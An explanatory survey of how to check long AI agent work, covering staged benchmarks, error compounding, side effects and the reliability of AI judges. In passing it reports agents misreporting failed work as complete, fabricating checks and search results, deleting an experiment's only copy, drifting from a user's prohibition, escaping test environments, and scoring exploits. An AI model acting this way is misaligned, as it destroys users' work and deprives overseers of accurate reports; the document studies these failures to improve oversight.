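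Each stage has its own set of tests, and most of these sets also recheck behaviour from earlier stages. In a database task, the first stage includes the components that store data and keep a log of changes. Indexes, which speed up searches, come later and depend on those components. A flaw in the log could get past every first-stage test and show up only when the agent adds an index.

Nine models attempted the tasks, and their successes and failures evidently came in clusters. After passing a stage, they passed the next one 70.2% of the time, but after failing a stage they did so only 14.1% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its stages but completed every stage in only 18.5% of its runs. If each stage had succeeded or failed independently, it would have completed a task with the median eight stages only about 1% of the time.

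A stage may be more likely to fail after a failed stage because defects carry over, or because some runs are more likely to fail at every stage. Suppose half of all runs pair a good model with an easy task and pass each stage 80% of the time, while the other half pair a weak model with a hard task and pass each stage 10% of the time. Even if no defects carried over, a stage would succeed 72% of the time after a pass and 23% of the time after a failure, because runs that pass a stage are more likely to be in the first group. Separating the two explanations would require starting later stages from a correct version of the earlier work, which Zeng and colleagues say they plan to do.

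Individual runs show more clearly how continued work can expose a fault. One agent, working on a new release, noticed that the program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Another agent, asked to build software that arranges the elements of a web page, passed every test it could see but got the size of "floats" (boxes that other content flows around) wrong. Two of the visible tests and 22 of the hidden ones covered the layout of floats.

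Agents in these tasks usually stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed. If an agent misreads the specification, it writes tests with the same misreading, and the faulty program passes them. In successful runs, agents were more likely to compare the program with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original application's behaviour. The source of the tests therefore matters to a reviewer as well as their number.

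The agent also hands over a closing report, and a busy reviewer may read little else. In 52% of failed stages, the report described the work as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing feature. Across all models, 65% of stages failed, compared with 57% of stages that had such a report. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more useful, since 43% of its stages failed overall but only 26% of those it reported as complete without naming a problem.

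The tests took a lot of preparation. OpenAI's earlier review had flagged 61.1% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions. Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent this by basing the instructions and tests for each stage on the same existing material, such as an official language specification. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice. The team also attacked its own scoring programs. In one early version, code that stored its previous answers appeared to make an encryption function run 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. In another, a background process overwrote the score. Testing a one-off job this way would take all of this preparation for a single use.

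The share of stages that models passed fell from 40.7% in the first fifth of a task to 27.8% in the last fifth. The length of the task may explain the drop, but later requests may also just be harder. A reviewer can also check finished work by having an agent build on it. The billing company could ask a second agent to add an unfamiliar feature, such as invoices in another currency, before it accepts the new system. That costs little when agents do the work, and it checks whether anyone can build on the code, which tests of the existing features do not.

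### Work without tests

Many long tasks end in a product that reviewers can't test by running it, such as a research plan. A reviewer might read all of a ten-page plan in an hour and still not know whether the research will succeed, because the plan doesn't contain the information needed to tell.

Kinniment and colleagues included work of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

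The first result is compatible with a good deal of progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that people usually judge a research idea by whether it is good enough to use. Several generations of models can therefore fail, each coming closer than the last, while nothing seems to improve. METR's more detailed ratings fit this account. On evaluation design, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

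These tasks are much better evidence about checkability than about length. Reading an argument and scoring it doesn't take weeks, but no program can determine whether the score is right, so people have to supply the standard. MirrorCode's largest tasks would take a person weeks, yet the results can be checked automatically. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found the same division inside AI companies. When progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding existing software, looking for security holes or making a program faster. They do much worse at problems that require strategic judgement or an understanding of what an opponent will do.

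Research results can be ambiguous even when they arrive quickly. If an agent designs a new test for AI models and every current model fails it, the test may be valid but hard, or a mistake may have made it impossible to pass. Someone has to investigate each failure to find out which. The Qwen team found that the training tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it often solved. Similarly, an experiment that finds no effect may mean that the idea was wrong or that the code had a bug.

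The choice of what to work on is even harder to judge, because the result may not arrive for months and nobody finds out what the rejected project would have produced. The result also depends partly on luck, since good researchers often back promising ideas that fail and poor researchers sometimes back bad ideas that work.

Suppose an experienced researcher chooses projects that succeed 30% of the time, and an agent chooses projects that succeed 20% of the time. One project from each is almost no evidence of who chooses better. By the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one), a company would need the results of about 290 projects chosen by each. If each project takes a person 8 hours, the comparison requires 4,640 hours of work, or a little over two working years. At 120 hours per project, it requires 69,600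 hours, or about 35 working years.

A company learns much more slowly whether it can trust an agent's judgement when projects are long, even if the outcome of each project is clear. It can collect 15 results from one-day projects in the time it takes to get one from a three-week project. Agents can do the projects faster than people, but only if the experiments don't have to wait for something slow, such as a large training run or a reaction from customers.

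Instead of waiting, one can use the reactions of the people who asked for the work. The Qwen team collected conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant, and had an AI judge label each reply from an engineer. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Misunderstandings accounted for 21.1% of the complaints, and tests will miss these if they are based on the same misunderstanding. But engineers with no complaint usually moved straight on to the next request, which may mean that the work was good or only that they had not yet noticed a problem.

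### Which jobs become benchmarks

Most of the evidence that agents can finish weeks-long jobs comes from jobs that a program can score. As Understanding AI notes, most AI benchmarks, like METR's, use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. This is reasonable, since researchers cannot run thousands of attempts if an expert has to spend a day judging each one. But it means the benchmarks do not represent long work in general.

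The preference for tasks that are easy to check also affects what models learn. According to *The Verification Horizon*, researchers who train agents commonly rewrite tasks to suit a particular verifier, leave out tasks that are hard to evaluate automatically, or score only some aspects of the work. As a result, models get the most practice on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

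If benchmark designers include only weeks-long jobs that have a reliable automatic check, they will end up with the same tasks and scores whether such jobs make up 90% or 5% of all weeks-long jobs. Adding more tasks chosen the same way won't help them estimate that share.

That ignorance makes a large difference to what the scores imply. If agents succeed at 80% of the jobs with a check and 20% of the others, their overall success rate is

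0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)

This comes to 74% if *q* is 90% and 23% if *q* is 5%. At 5%, people would also have to judge 95 of every 100 jobs without a reliable automatic check.

Information from inside AI companies suggests that agents do worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, though Newsroom America says people disagree about how to interpret the difference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal figures with estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

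These comparisons measure how often agents succeed, and agents may fail for reasons other than a hard-to-check result. Employees' tasks may also be messier or depend on unwritten knowledge. So we cannot infer *q* from the size of the difference.

To estimate *q*, researchers would have to sample jobs from companies' real work first, then count how many have a check that would settle whether the work is good. METR's 2025 study started roughly this way, with real requests from working software projects, but kept only those that came with tests. Counting the requests without tests would give a first estimate for jobs of a few hours. A company could make the same estimate for weeks-long jobs by reviewing the projects it finished last year.

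## Do errors and side effects build up over a long run?

If an agent makes mistakes at a steady rate, the chance that its work contains none falls quickly as the job gets longer. Suppose defects arise independently of one another at a rate of *r* per hour of work, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Divide a task of *h* hours into *n* equal slices. When the slices are very short, each has a probability of about *rh*/*n* of containing a defect, so the chance that all of them are clean is

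(1 − *rh*/*n*)^*n*

As *n* grows, this approaches exp(−*rh*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

If an agent introduces 0.05 defects per hour (an invented rate), or one every 20 hours, a 40-hour job contains two defects on average and has a 13.5% chance of containing none. A 160-hour job contains eight on average and has a 0.03% chance of containing none. If checks along the way catch 90% of the defects (also an invented figure) and the agent repairs those without adding new ones, the rate of surviving defects falls to 0.005 per hour. The chance of finishing with no defects then rises to 82% for the 40-hour job and 45% for the 160-hour job.

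For the 160-hour job to have the same 82% chance as the 40-hour one of ending up with no defects, the checks would have to catch 97.5% of defects. Each time the task doubles in length, the share of defects that the checks can miss halves. A reviewer who examines only four hours' worth of the finished work has an 18% chance of finding a defect, whether the job took 40 hours or 160, although nearly every 160-hour job has at least one.

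In this model, the number of defects per hour stays the same, so a longer job has no more defects per line, but it is much less likely to be free of them. That matters a great deal for a proof, which one wrong step can invalidate, and less for a billing system whose owner can tolerate a few misprinted dates.

The model relies on three assumptions, none of which holds very well: the defect rate is the same for every job and every hour, one mistake does not lead to another, and agents never repair their own mistakes.

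### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord applied the same formula to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, its 50% time horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

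The formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. He judged that the formula fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

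People fit the pattern less well. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, so a constant risk of failure would give them a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks. Their actual rate was above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate. He reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a better description has a risk of failure that falls over the course of a task, for every AI model in the data. In the revised formula, the chance of success on a task of length *h* is

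2^(−(*h*/*T*)^*k*)

where *T* is the 50% horizon. Setting *k* to 1 gives the original half-life, and a smaller *k* means that the risk falls faster. The estimates are about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, which gives these success rates:

| Task length | Half-life (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
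| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life suggests, and worse on short ones. We still can't tell from the data how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability. The revised formula gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the one from METR's type of curve, and Ord notes that both fit the data about equally well.

A falling risk may mean that agents become more careful as they work, but it can also appear when a set of tasks mixes easy and hard ones, as Ord's first paper explains in a footnote. Suppose half of all jobs produce one defect per 100 hours and the other half produce nine, so the average is still 0.05 per hour. Then 35% of jobs are clean at 40 hours and 10% at 160 hours, and almost all the clean 160-hour jobs are easy ones. If every job had the average rate, only 13.5% and 0.03% would be clean. The mix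 makes the share of clean 160-hour jobs about 300 times as high, so an average defect rate is a poor predictor of the quality of a particular long job.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's first paper, offers a different explanation. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include one that is especially hard. To represent this, the task is assigned *a* random numbers, in proportion to its length, and the AI model is assigned *b*, which represents its ability. The model succeeds if it has the highest number, so its chance of success is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Doubling the length of a task at the 50% horizon then lowers the chance to 33%, whereas the half-life formula gives 25%.

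This is METR's curve with *β* equal to 1, and the values of *β* fitted to 14 language models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Both explanations are simplifications, since agents can also fail on easier parts, as the post concedes, and can recover from small errors, which Ord's formula ignores. Ord replied that he saw his formula as a first approximation for other explanations to improve on. The choice of explanation matters to a reviewer because she can start by checking the hardest part of a job if most failures come from there.

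These curves all show how often agents fail METR's automatic scoring, and some of those failures are on tasks that the agent could not do at all. So the curves don't give the defect rate of work that a company would receive and might accept.

### Making the same task longer

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in difficulty as well as length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two by lengthening a task without making any step harder. They gave a language model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

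If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects an error, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. Its success rate falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible, even when short tests show almost no progress.

Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment were getting the whole sequence right less than half the time within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, though even a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would reduce the chance of a fully correct sequence to about half by turn 15.

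Models that reason before answering did far better. In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, or about one error in 10,000 steps if errors are independent, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed on lists of more than six words.

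HORIZON, the benchmark that counts the fewest actions a task requires, uses more realistic tasks. Wang and colleagues built families of web, operating-system, database and robot-arm tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both well behind the leading agents of late 2026.

On the web, operating-system and database tasks, success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on the web tasks and later on the other two. With a constant defect rate, success would instead decline by a steady proportion. On the robot-arm tasks, success fell sharply from the start. Over three successive extensions, GPT-5-mini's success rate went from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. These figures come from three repetitions whose results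 varied by up to 23 percentage points, so they are too noisy to distinguish one curve from another.

The choice of starting tasks probably exaggerates some of the early decline. For the web and operating-system families, the team began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a first trial, and some of those successes were probably luck. That luck would not explain a collapse several extensions later, which may happen because the added parts are harder or because the agent reaches a limit on how much it can keep track of.

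The HORIZON paper favours the second explanation and reports that planning and memory errors come to dominate as tasks get longer. However, its chart of failure types groups them by field, not by task length. Its examples still show how an early error can affect later work. In one, an agent builds a table for later use and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every analysis that uses the table is then wrong in the same way, and each new query looks consistent with the last.

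### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues also tested directly whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its last total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from training models to continue text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

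The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This exception matters because the leading agents of 2026 also reason before answering. Telling models to recheck their totals helped much less. It improved the Gemma3 models' early turns, but the extra text soon filled their context windows, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

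Showing a model only its most recent turns helped more, but this works only for tasks like the Towers of Hanoi, where the next step doesn't depend on earlier turns.

Mistakes cluster in realistic work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, used a command line or analysed biological data. People marked the first mistake in each run, and the software and command-line runs also had a label for every step. After a wrong step, the next step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong as after a correct one.

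Errors can cluster without self-conditioning. One false belief can cause several wrong steps, and some runs may be harder throughout, which may also explain the clustered failures in Multi-step SWE. Suppose a step is wrong 2% of the time after a correct step and 24% of the time after a wrong one. A run of 100 steps then contains about 2.6 wrong steps on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. If wrong steps were equally frequent but independent, that chance would be 7%. Whatever its cause, clustering leaves more runs free of errors and concentrates the errors in the rest, so a reviewer who finds one error has good reason to search the steps around it.

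### Where errors enter

Three studies from 2026 traced failures back to where they began. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by seven AI models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They marked three points in each run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the first point by step 7, the second by about step 12 and the third by about step 16. An agent would typically have had only about five steps to save the run, with no visible sign of trouble during those steps.

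Here, "past saving" means that the agent did not recover, though recovery may have been possible. The researchers also identified the deciding error with hindsight.

In their dependability study, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly answering research questions. The error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, that error was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out.

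Early errors alone do not rule out a constant defect rate. If 160-hour jobs average eight randomly placed defects, the first will usually occur in the first tenth of the work. If 40-hour jobs average two, the median position of the first defect, among jobs that have any, is 28% of the way through. A median of 18% lies between those figures, so it is roughly what we would expect if errors were equally likely at any time and the first serious one decided the outcome.

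Early errors still matter a good deal for checking because they have more time to spread. Rahman and colleagues found that the mistakes that start a failure are mostly errors in reasoning and planning. Invalid commands were more common, but most of them resulted from earlier problems. A reviewer of the billing system might therefore gain more by spending an hour on the agent's plan from the first day than on its failed commands from the third week.

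The dependability study also found that in 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances it had for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

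Noticing a problem did not help much either. An error was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. Typically, the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief and soon returned to the same loop.

Wang and colleagues then asked which safeguards could have seen each error and acted on the part of the system it affected:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs within its reach |
|---|---|
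| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed before work starts | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the real environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

In 35 runs, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to correct it. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

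These are judgements about what a safeguard could have reached, not results from running the agents again with the safeguard in place. An AI model, Claude, made all the annotations. In 59% of the runs that had an earlier human label, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label. The bigger limitation is that the study includes only failed runs. It leaves out any run where an agent noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded, so the figures don't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

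### How often agents repair their mistakes

Rahman and colleagues included successful runs, so their study gives a better idea of how often agents recover. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. They noticed the mistake at some point in 61.5% of runs and never detected it in the other 38.5%, so they evidently fail to overcome many of the mistakes they notice.

Whether agents recovered from errors depended on the task and the feedback it provided, not on the software framework that ran them. Agents repairing software often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and failed tests exposed them. Agents on the command-line tasks more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. Agents should therefore recover more easily when their work includes frequent, informative tests, whatever its length. For example, an agent may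 have hundreds of chances to discover an error in a long coding job and none in a short research plan.

As a rough guide, if agents repaired 30.5% of the defects in the simple model, the chance of a clean job would rise from 13.5% to 25% at 40 hours, and from 0.03% to 0.4% at 160 hours. The 30.5% figure was measured on whole runs, many of which contained several mistakes, so agents may repair a larger share of individual mistakes. But if the true share is near 30%, a long job needs other checks as well.

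Agents could look for their own mistakes more often. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 runs on 45 command-line tasks by agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, sorted what the agents wrote into planning, acting, interpreting results, verifying, correcting themselves and working off-task. Verification made up at most 14% of the output in any set-up. It was almost absent early in a run and most common at the end.

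Runs with more verification succeeded more often. Among the third of runs with the smallest share of verification, 36% passed, compared with 74% among the third with the largest share. Every successful run included some verification.

This is a correlation, and some of it probably arises because success leads to more verification. An agent that never gets its program working has little to verify, and one that finishes early has time left for checks. About a quarter of the runs in the top third failed anyway. To find out how much verification helps, researchers would have to make agents verify more on the same tasks and compare the results.

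Checking during the work also limits how much work depends on a defect before anyone finds it. In the simple model, a check that catches 90% of defects leaves the same number whether it happens every day or only at the end. In a 160-hour job with one defect every 20 hours, the first arrives after about 20 hours on average. If all later work depends on it and the only check comes at the end, the agent may have to redo 140 hours of work. With a check every eight hours, each defect spoils about four hours of work, so eight defects spoil about 32.

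Agents' records also get harder to use as they grow. Shen and colleagues sampled steps from agents' runs and asked GPT-5.5 which earlier steps the agent needed at each one. Over a run, the number of earlier steps grew from about 5 to about 30, while the number it judged necessary grew only from 1.4 to 3.0. This makes it harder for the agent to find the steps it needs, but a reviewer might need very little of the record to judge a single step if something could reliably pick out the right parts.

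### Side effects

A wrongly sent message or a deleted record doesn't show up in the finished artifact, so a reviewer can find it only by checking the steps the agent took or a log of changes made outside the artifact.

Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It made room by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation. The agent then finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

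On long jobs, an agent may also stop following a prohibition that the user gave only once, at the start. In an example from the HORIZON team, a user tells an agent never to touch the part of a database that holds payments. Much later, during a routine clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index there. The instruction is still in the agent's context, but it no longer affects what the agent does. If the agent had deleted the index, ordinary tests of the database might still have passed, because losing an index usually makes searches slower without changing their results.

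The risk of damage grows with the number of outside actions. If each action has a 1% chance of causing harm (again an invented figure), a job with 12 actions has an 11% chance of causing harm at least once, and a job with 48 has a 38% chance. A check at the end can remove a defect from the product, but it can't stop a harmful message that has already been sent.

Attempts at repair can also cause new side effects. Wang and colleagues explain in their dependability study that an agent returned to an earlier saved state may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Conventional software guards against this by attaching an identifying key to each request, so the receiving system can ignore duplicates. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, and the wording or content may change. If the software derives the key from the request's text, the key will change too,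 and a customer could receive two refunds.

A useful log would record every change the agent makes to outside systems as it happens, with the time, the system affected and the values before and after. The mail server, the database and the payment service should produce the log themselves, because an agent will not report a mistake it has not noticed. For the billing job, the log would show the loosened database permissions in one line, and the reviewer could check whether a later line shows them restored.

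The log has to cover every way the agent can act, including through any browser where an employee is already signed in. It has to record both what the agent reads and what it changes, because a log of changes alone would not show that the agent had read customers' card numbers.

There is very little evidence on how quickly side effects accumulate in practice. In 92 of the 95 failed runs in the dependability study, the agents never touched a shared or outside system, because most research benchmarks confine agents to sealed environments. However, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents leaving test environments and entering other systems. Estimating the rate of harmful actions in ordinary work would require companies to publish how many actions their agents take on outside systems, and how many of those the companies later reversed or needed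 to reverse but could not.

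## Can an AI judge stay accurate on longer work?

Because most companies won't pay people to read everything their agents do, many use an AI judge for some of the checking. If the judge stays accurate as the work gets longer, a company can give its agents longer tasks without hiring more reviewers. Otherwise, the company may accept more and more bad work without noticing.

### Why longer runs can be easier to judge

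The most encouraging results come from tasks on websites and desktop computers. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1,300 runs in two simulated environments, VisualWebArena for the web and OSWorld for the desktop. One web task was to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart. The judge saw each whole run as a series of screenshots and actions, then labelled it a success, partial success or failure. Only "success" counted as acceptance. Scripts that could inspect the environment supplied the correct verdicts.

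The researchers then grouped the runs by length and averaged the results of three judges (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5):

| Steps in the run | Runs that succeeded | Correct verdicts | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 1–5 | 57% | 68% | 91% | 60% |
| Web, 6–19 | 36% | 61% | 88% | 54% |
| Web, over 20 | 17% | 65% | 64% | 35% |
| Desktop, 1–10 | 54% | 71% | 97% | 59% |
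| Desktop, 11–20 | 20% | 59% | 97% | 51% |
| Desktop, 21–30 | 16% | 67% | 89% | 37% |
| Desktop, over 30 | 2% | 89% | 67% | 11% |

The share of failed runs that the judges accepted fell steadily with length, from 60% to 35% on the web and from 59% to 51%, 37% and then 11% on the desktop. Overall accuracy rose clearly only for the longest desktop runs, where it reached 89%. That figure overstates how well the judges did, because 98% of those runs failed and a program that rejected every run would have been right 98% of the time. The 67% acceptance rate for successful runs in that group is based on only about nine verdicts.

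"Long" here means that the agent took more than 20 or 30 steps, mostly on tasks a person could do in minutes. That may be far more steps than the task required. Andrade and colleagues think this explains most of the result, because an agent still going after 30 steps has usually gone wrong. In some of its failed runs, the desktop agent repeatedly opened irrelevant applications or deleted files, which a judge can easily see is wrong.

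Other studies also find that long runs tend to fail. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 707 runs went over their step limit, and human annotators labelled 94% of them failures. *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, found that success dropped most sharply once a run was longer than successful runs usually are. A judge could do fairly well on such runs just by counting steps.

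That clue disappears when a task needs thousands of steps, because successful runs are long too. Better agents may also fail less obviously. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent's wrong guess about a bug affects which files it opens next and which edits seem plausible, so a failed run can be long and coherent. Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that, on long tasks, strong agents may cause problems that the study's data could not reveal.

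### When judges get worse with length

*OSReward* (2026) reports the opposite trend on runs from OSWorld, the same desktop environment. Past 16 steps, the judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs it accepted rose from 20% to 37%. This judge saw only the last five screenshots, which often don't show whether the agent completed the earlier parts of a long task. The judges in the other study saw everything, which may explain the difference. But in a separate test, giving judges up to 16 screenshots did not make them more accurate overall, so the missing screenshots are probably not the whole explanation.

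*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on what it sees. Mohammadi inserted a fault into one step of otherwise correct runs in a simulated customer-support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the correct versions just as often because it received the same text for both. When the same model checked each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

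These runs were simple enough for a program to label exactly, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how well a judge would check weeks-long work. Any study of judges still needs to measure how often the judge rejects the same run without the fault, because a judge that rejects half of all runs at random will "catch" about half the faults without being able to detect any.

Judges have more trouble saying where a run went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested several methods of finding the step that caused a run to fail. Existing methods found it in 35–50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of the longest ones. A new method, which tracks errors and whether the agent later corrects them, still found it in just over 20% of the longest runs. An earlier study, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), found that accuracy at this task fell to nearly zero on the longest records.

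Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a longer run has more steps to choose from. A judge that guesses at random finds the right step 10% of the time in a run of 10 steps and 1% of the time in a run of 100. Accuracy of 14% in the longer run would therefore be 14 times the chance rate, while 40% in the shorter run would be four times the chance rate. But at 14% accuracy, the judge would still be little help to a developer who wants to repair the work, because it would point to the wrong step about six times out of seven.

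A judge can avoid some of the problem by comparing attempts before they are finished. Yao and colleagues had a judge do this for attempts at the same software repair, and the agent then continued only the most promising ones. The judge wrote a scoring guide for each stage, using lessons from past cases where judges had misranked attempts. With the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, choosing among eight attempts at random solved 58.6% of the repairs. The early judge reached 67.6% when it compared attempts every 60 turns, while the best competing judge reached 63.4% using nearly three times as many tokens. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 76.2% of the repairs, so the early judge achieved about half the gain that a perfect choice would have. Part of that gain came from steering the agent's effort, so it doesn't measure only how well the judge evaluates unfinished work.

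### When the agent is stronger than its judge

Developers give their longest tasks to their strongest agents, so the relative ability of judge and agent matters as well as length. Andrade and colleagues compared several pairings on the web tasks:

| Judge | Agent | Runs that succeeded | Correct verdicts | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 65% | 53% |
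| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 70% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 68% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 56% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 55% | 58% |

Both judges accepted more of the strongest agent's failures than of the weaker agents'. When judging the same agent, the older judge model accepted a share of failures about 20 percentage points higher than the newer one did.

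Newer models show a similar pattern. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, assess customer-service conversations by a Claude agent and by GPT-4o. On the same tasks, the judges accepted Claude's failures 17 to 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's. Because the paper compared only two agents, the difference may come from their habits rather than their ability. For example, the service's rules told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, and a strict judge penalises agents for doing so even when the benchmark's own scoring ignores it. Either way, an error rate measured on one agent may be wrong for the next, so a company that upgrades its agent has to test its judge again.

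Andrade and colleagues reduced the errors by having the judge describe how someone would normally do such a task before seeing the run, then compare the run with that description. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this reduced the share of failed runs it accepted from 45% to 24% across both environments, although it also accepted fewer successful runs (88% instead of 94%). For GPT-5, the share of failed runs accepted fell from 22% to 13%.

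Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict barely helped. On failed web runs, a single verdict was correct only 48% of the time, so the majority was often wrong too. The order of the two steps also matters. When the judge wrote its description and verdict together, the improvement almost vanished, apparently because it adapted the description to fit what the agent had done.

### Judging whole programs

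Web tasks are very different from building a new billing system. *The Verification Horizon* describes the closest test of a judge on large software, in which the Qwen team built an AI evaluator for entire code repositories. The team used 104 tasks from the NL2Repo benchmark, where an agent writes a complete project from a description. For each task, the team kept up to four programs by different AI models, chosen to vary in quality. The evaluator turned the description into a checklist, examined each program and gave it an overall score. The team then compared those scores with the results of the original project's tests, which served as the standard.

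The team identified the evaluator's faults one at a time and changed its instructions to deal with each:

1. It often read the code without running it, and therefore approved code that looked plausible but did not work. When it did write tests, they were too few or too simple.
2. It tested individual functions but not the whole program. A program that could not even start, for instance because two parts had conflicting names, could still get a high score.
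3. It forgot that it was the judge. Sometimes it repaired the code before scoring it, ran the program's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for tests that failed.
4. It read far more of the code than it needed, which left less of its limited context for the parts that mattered.

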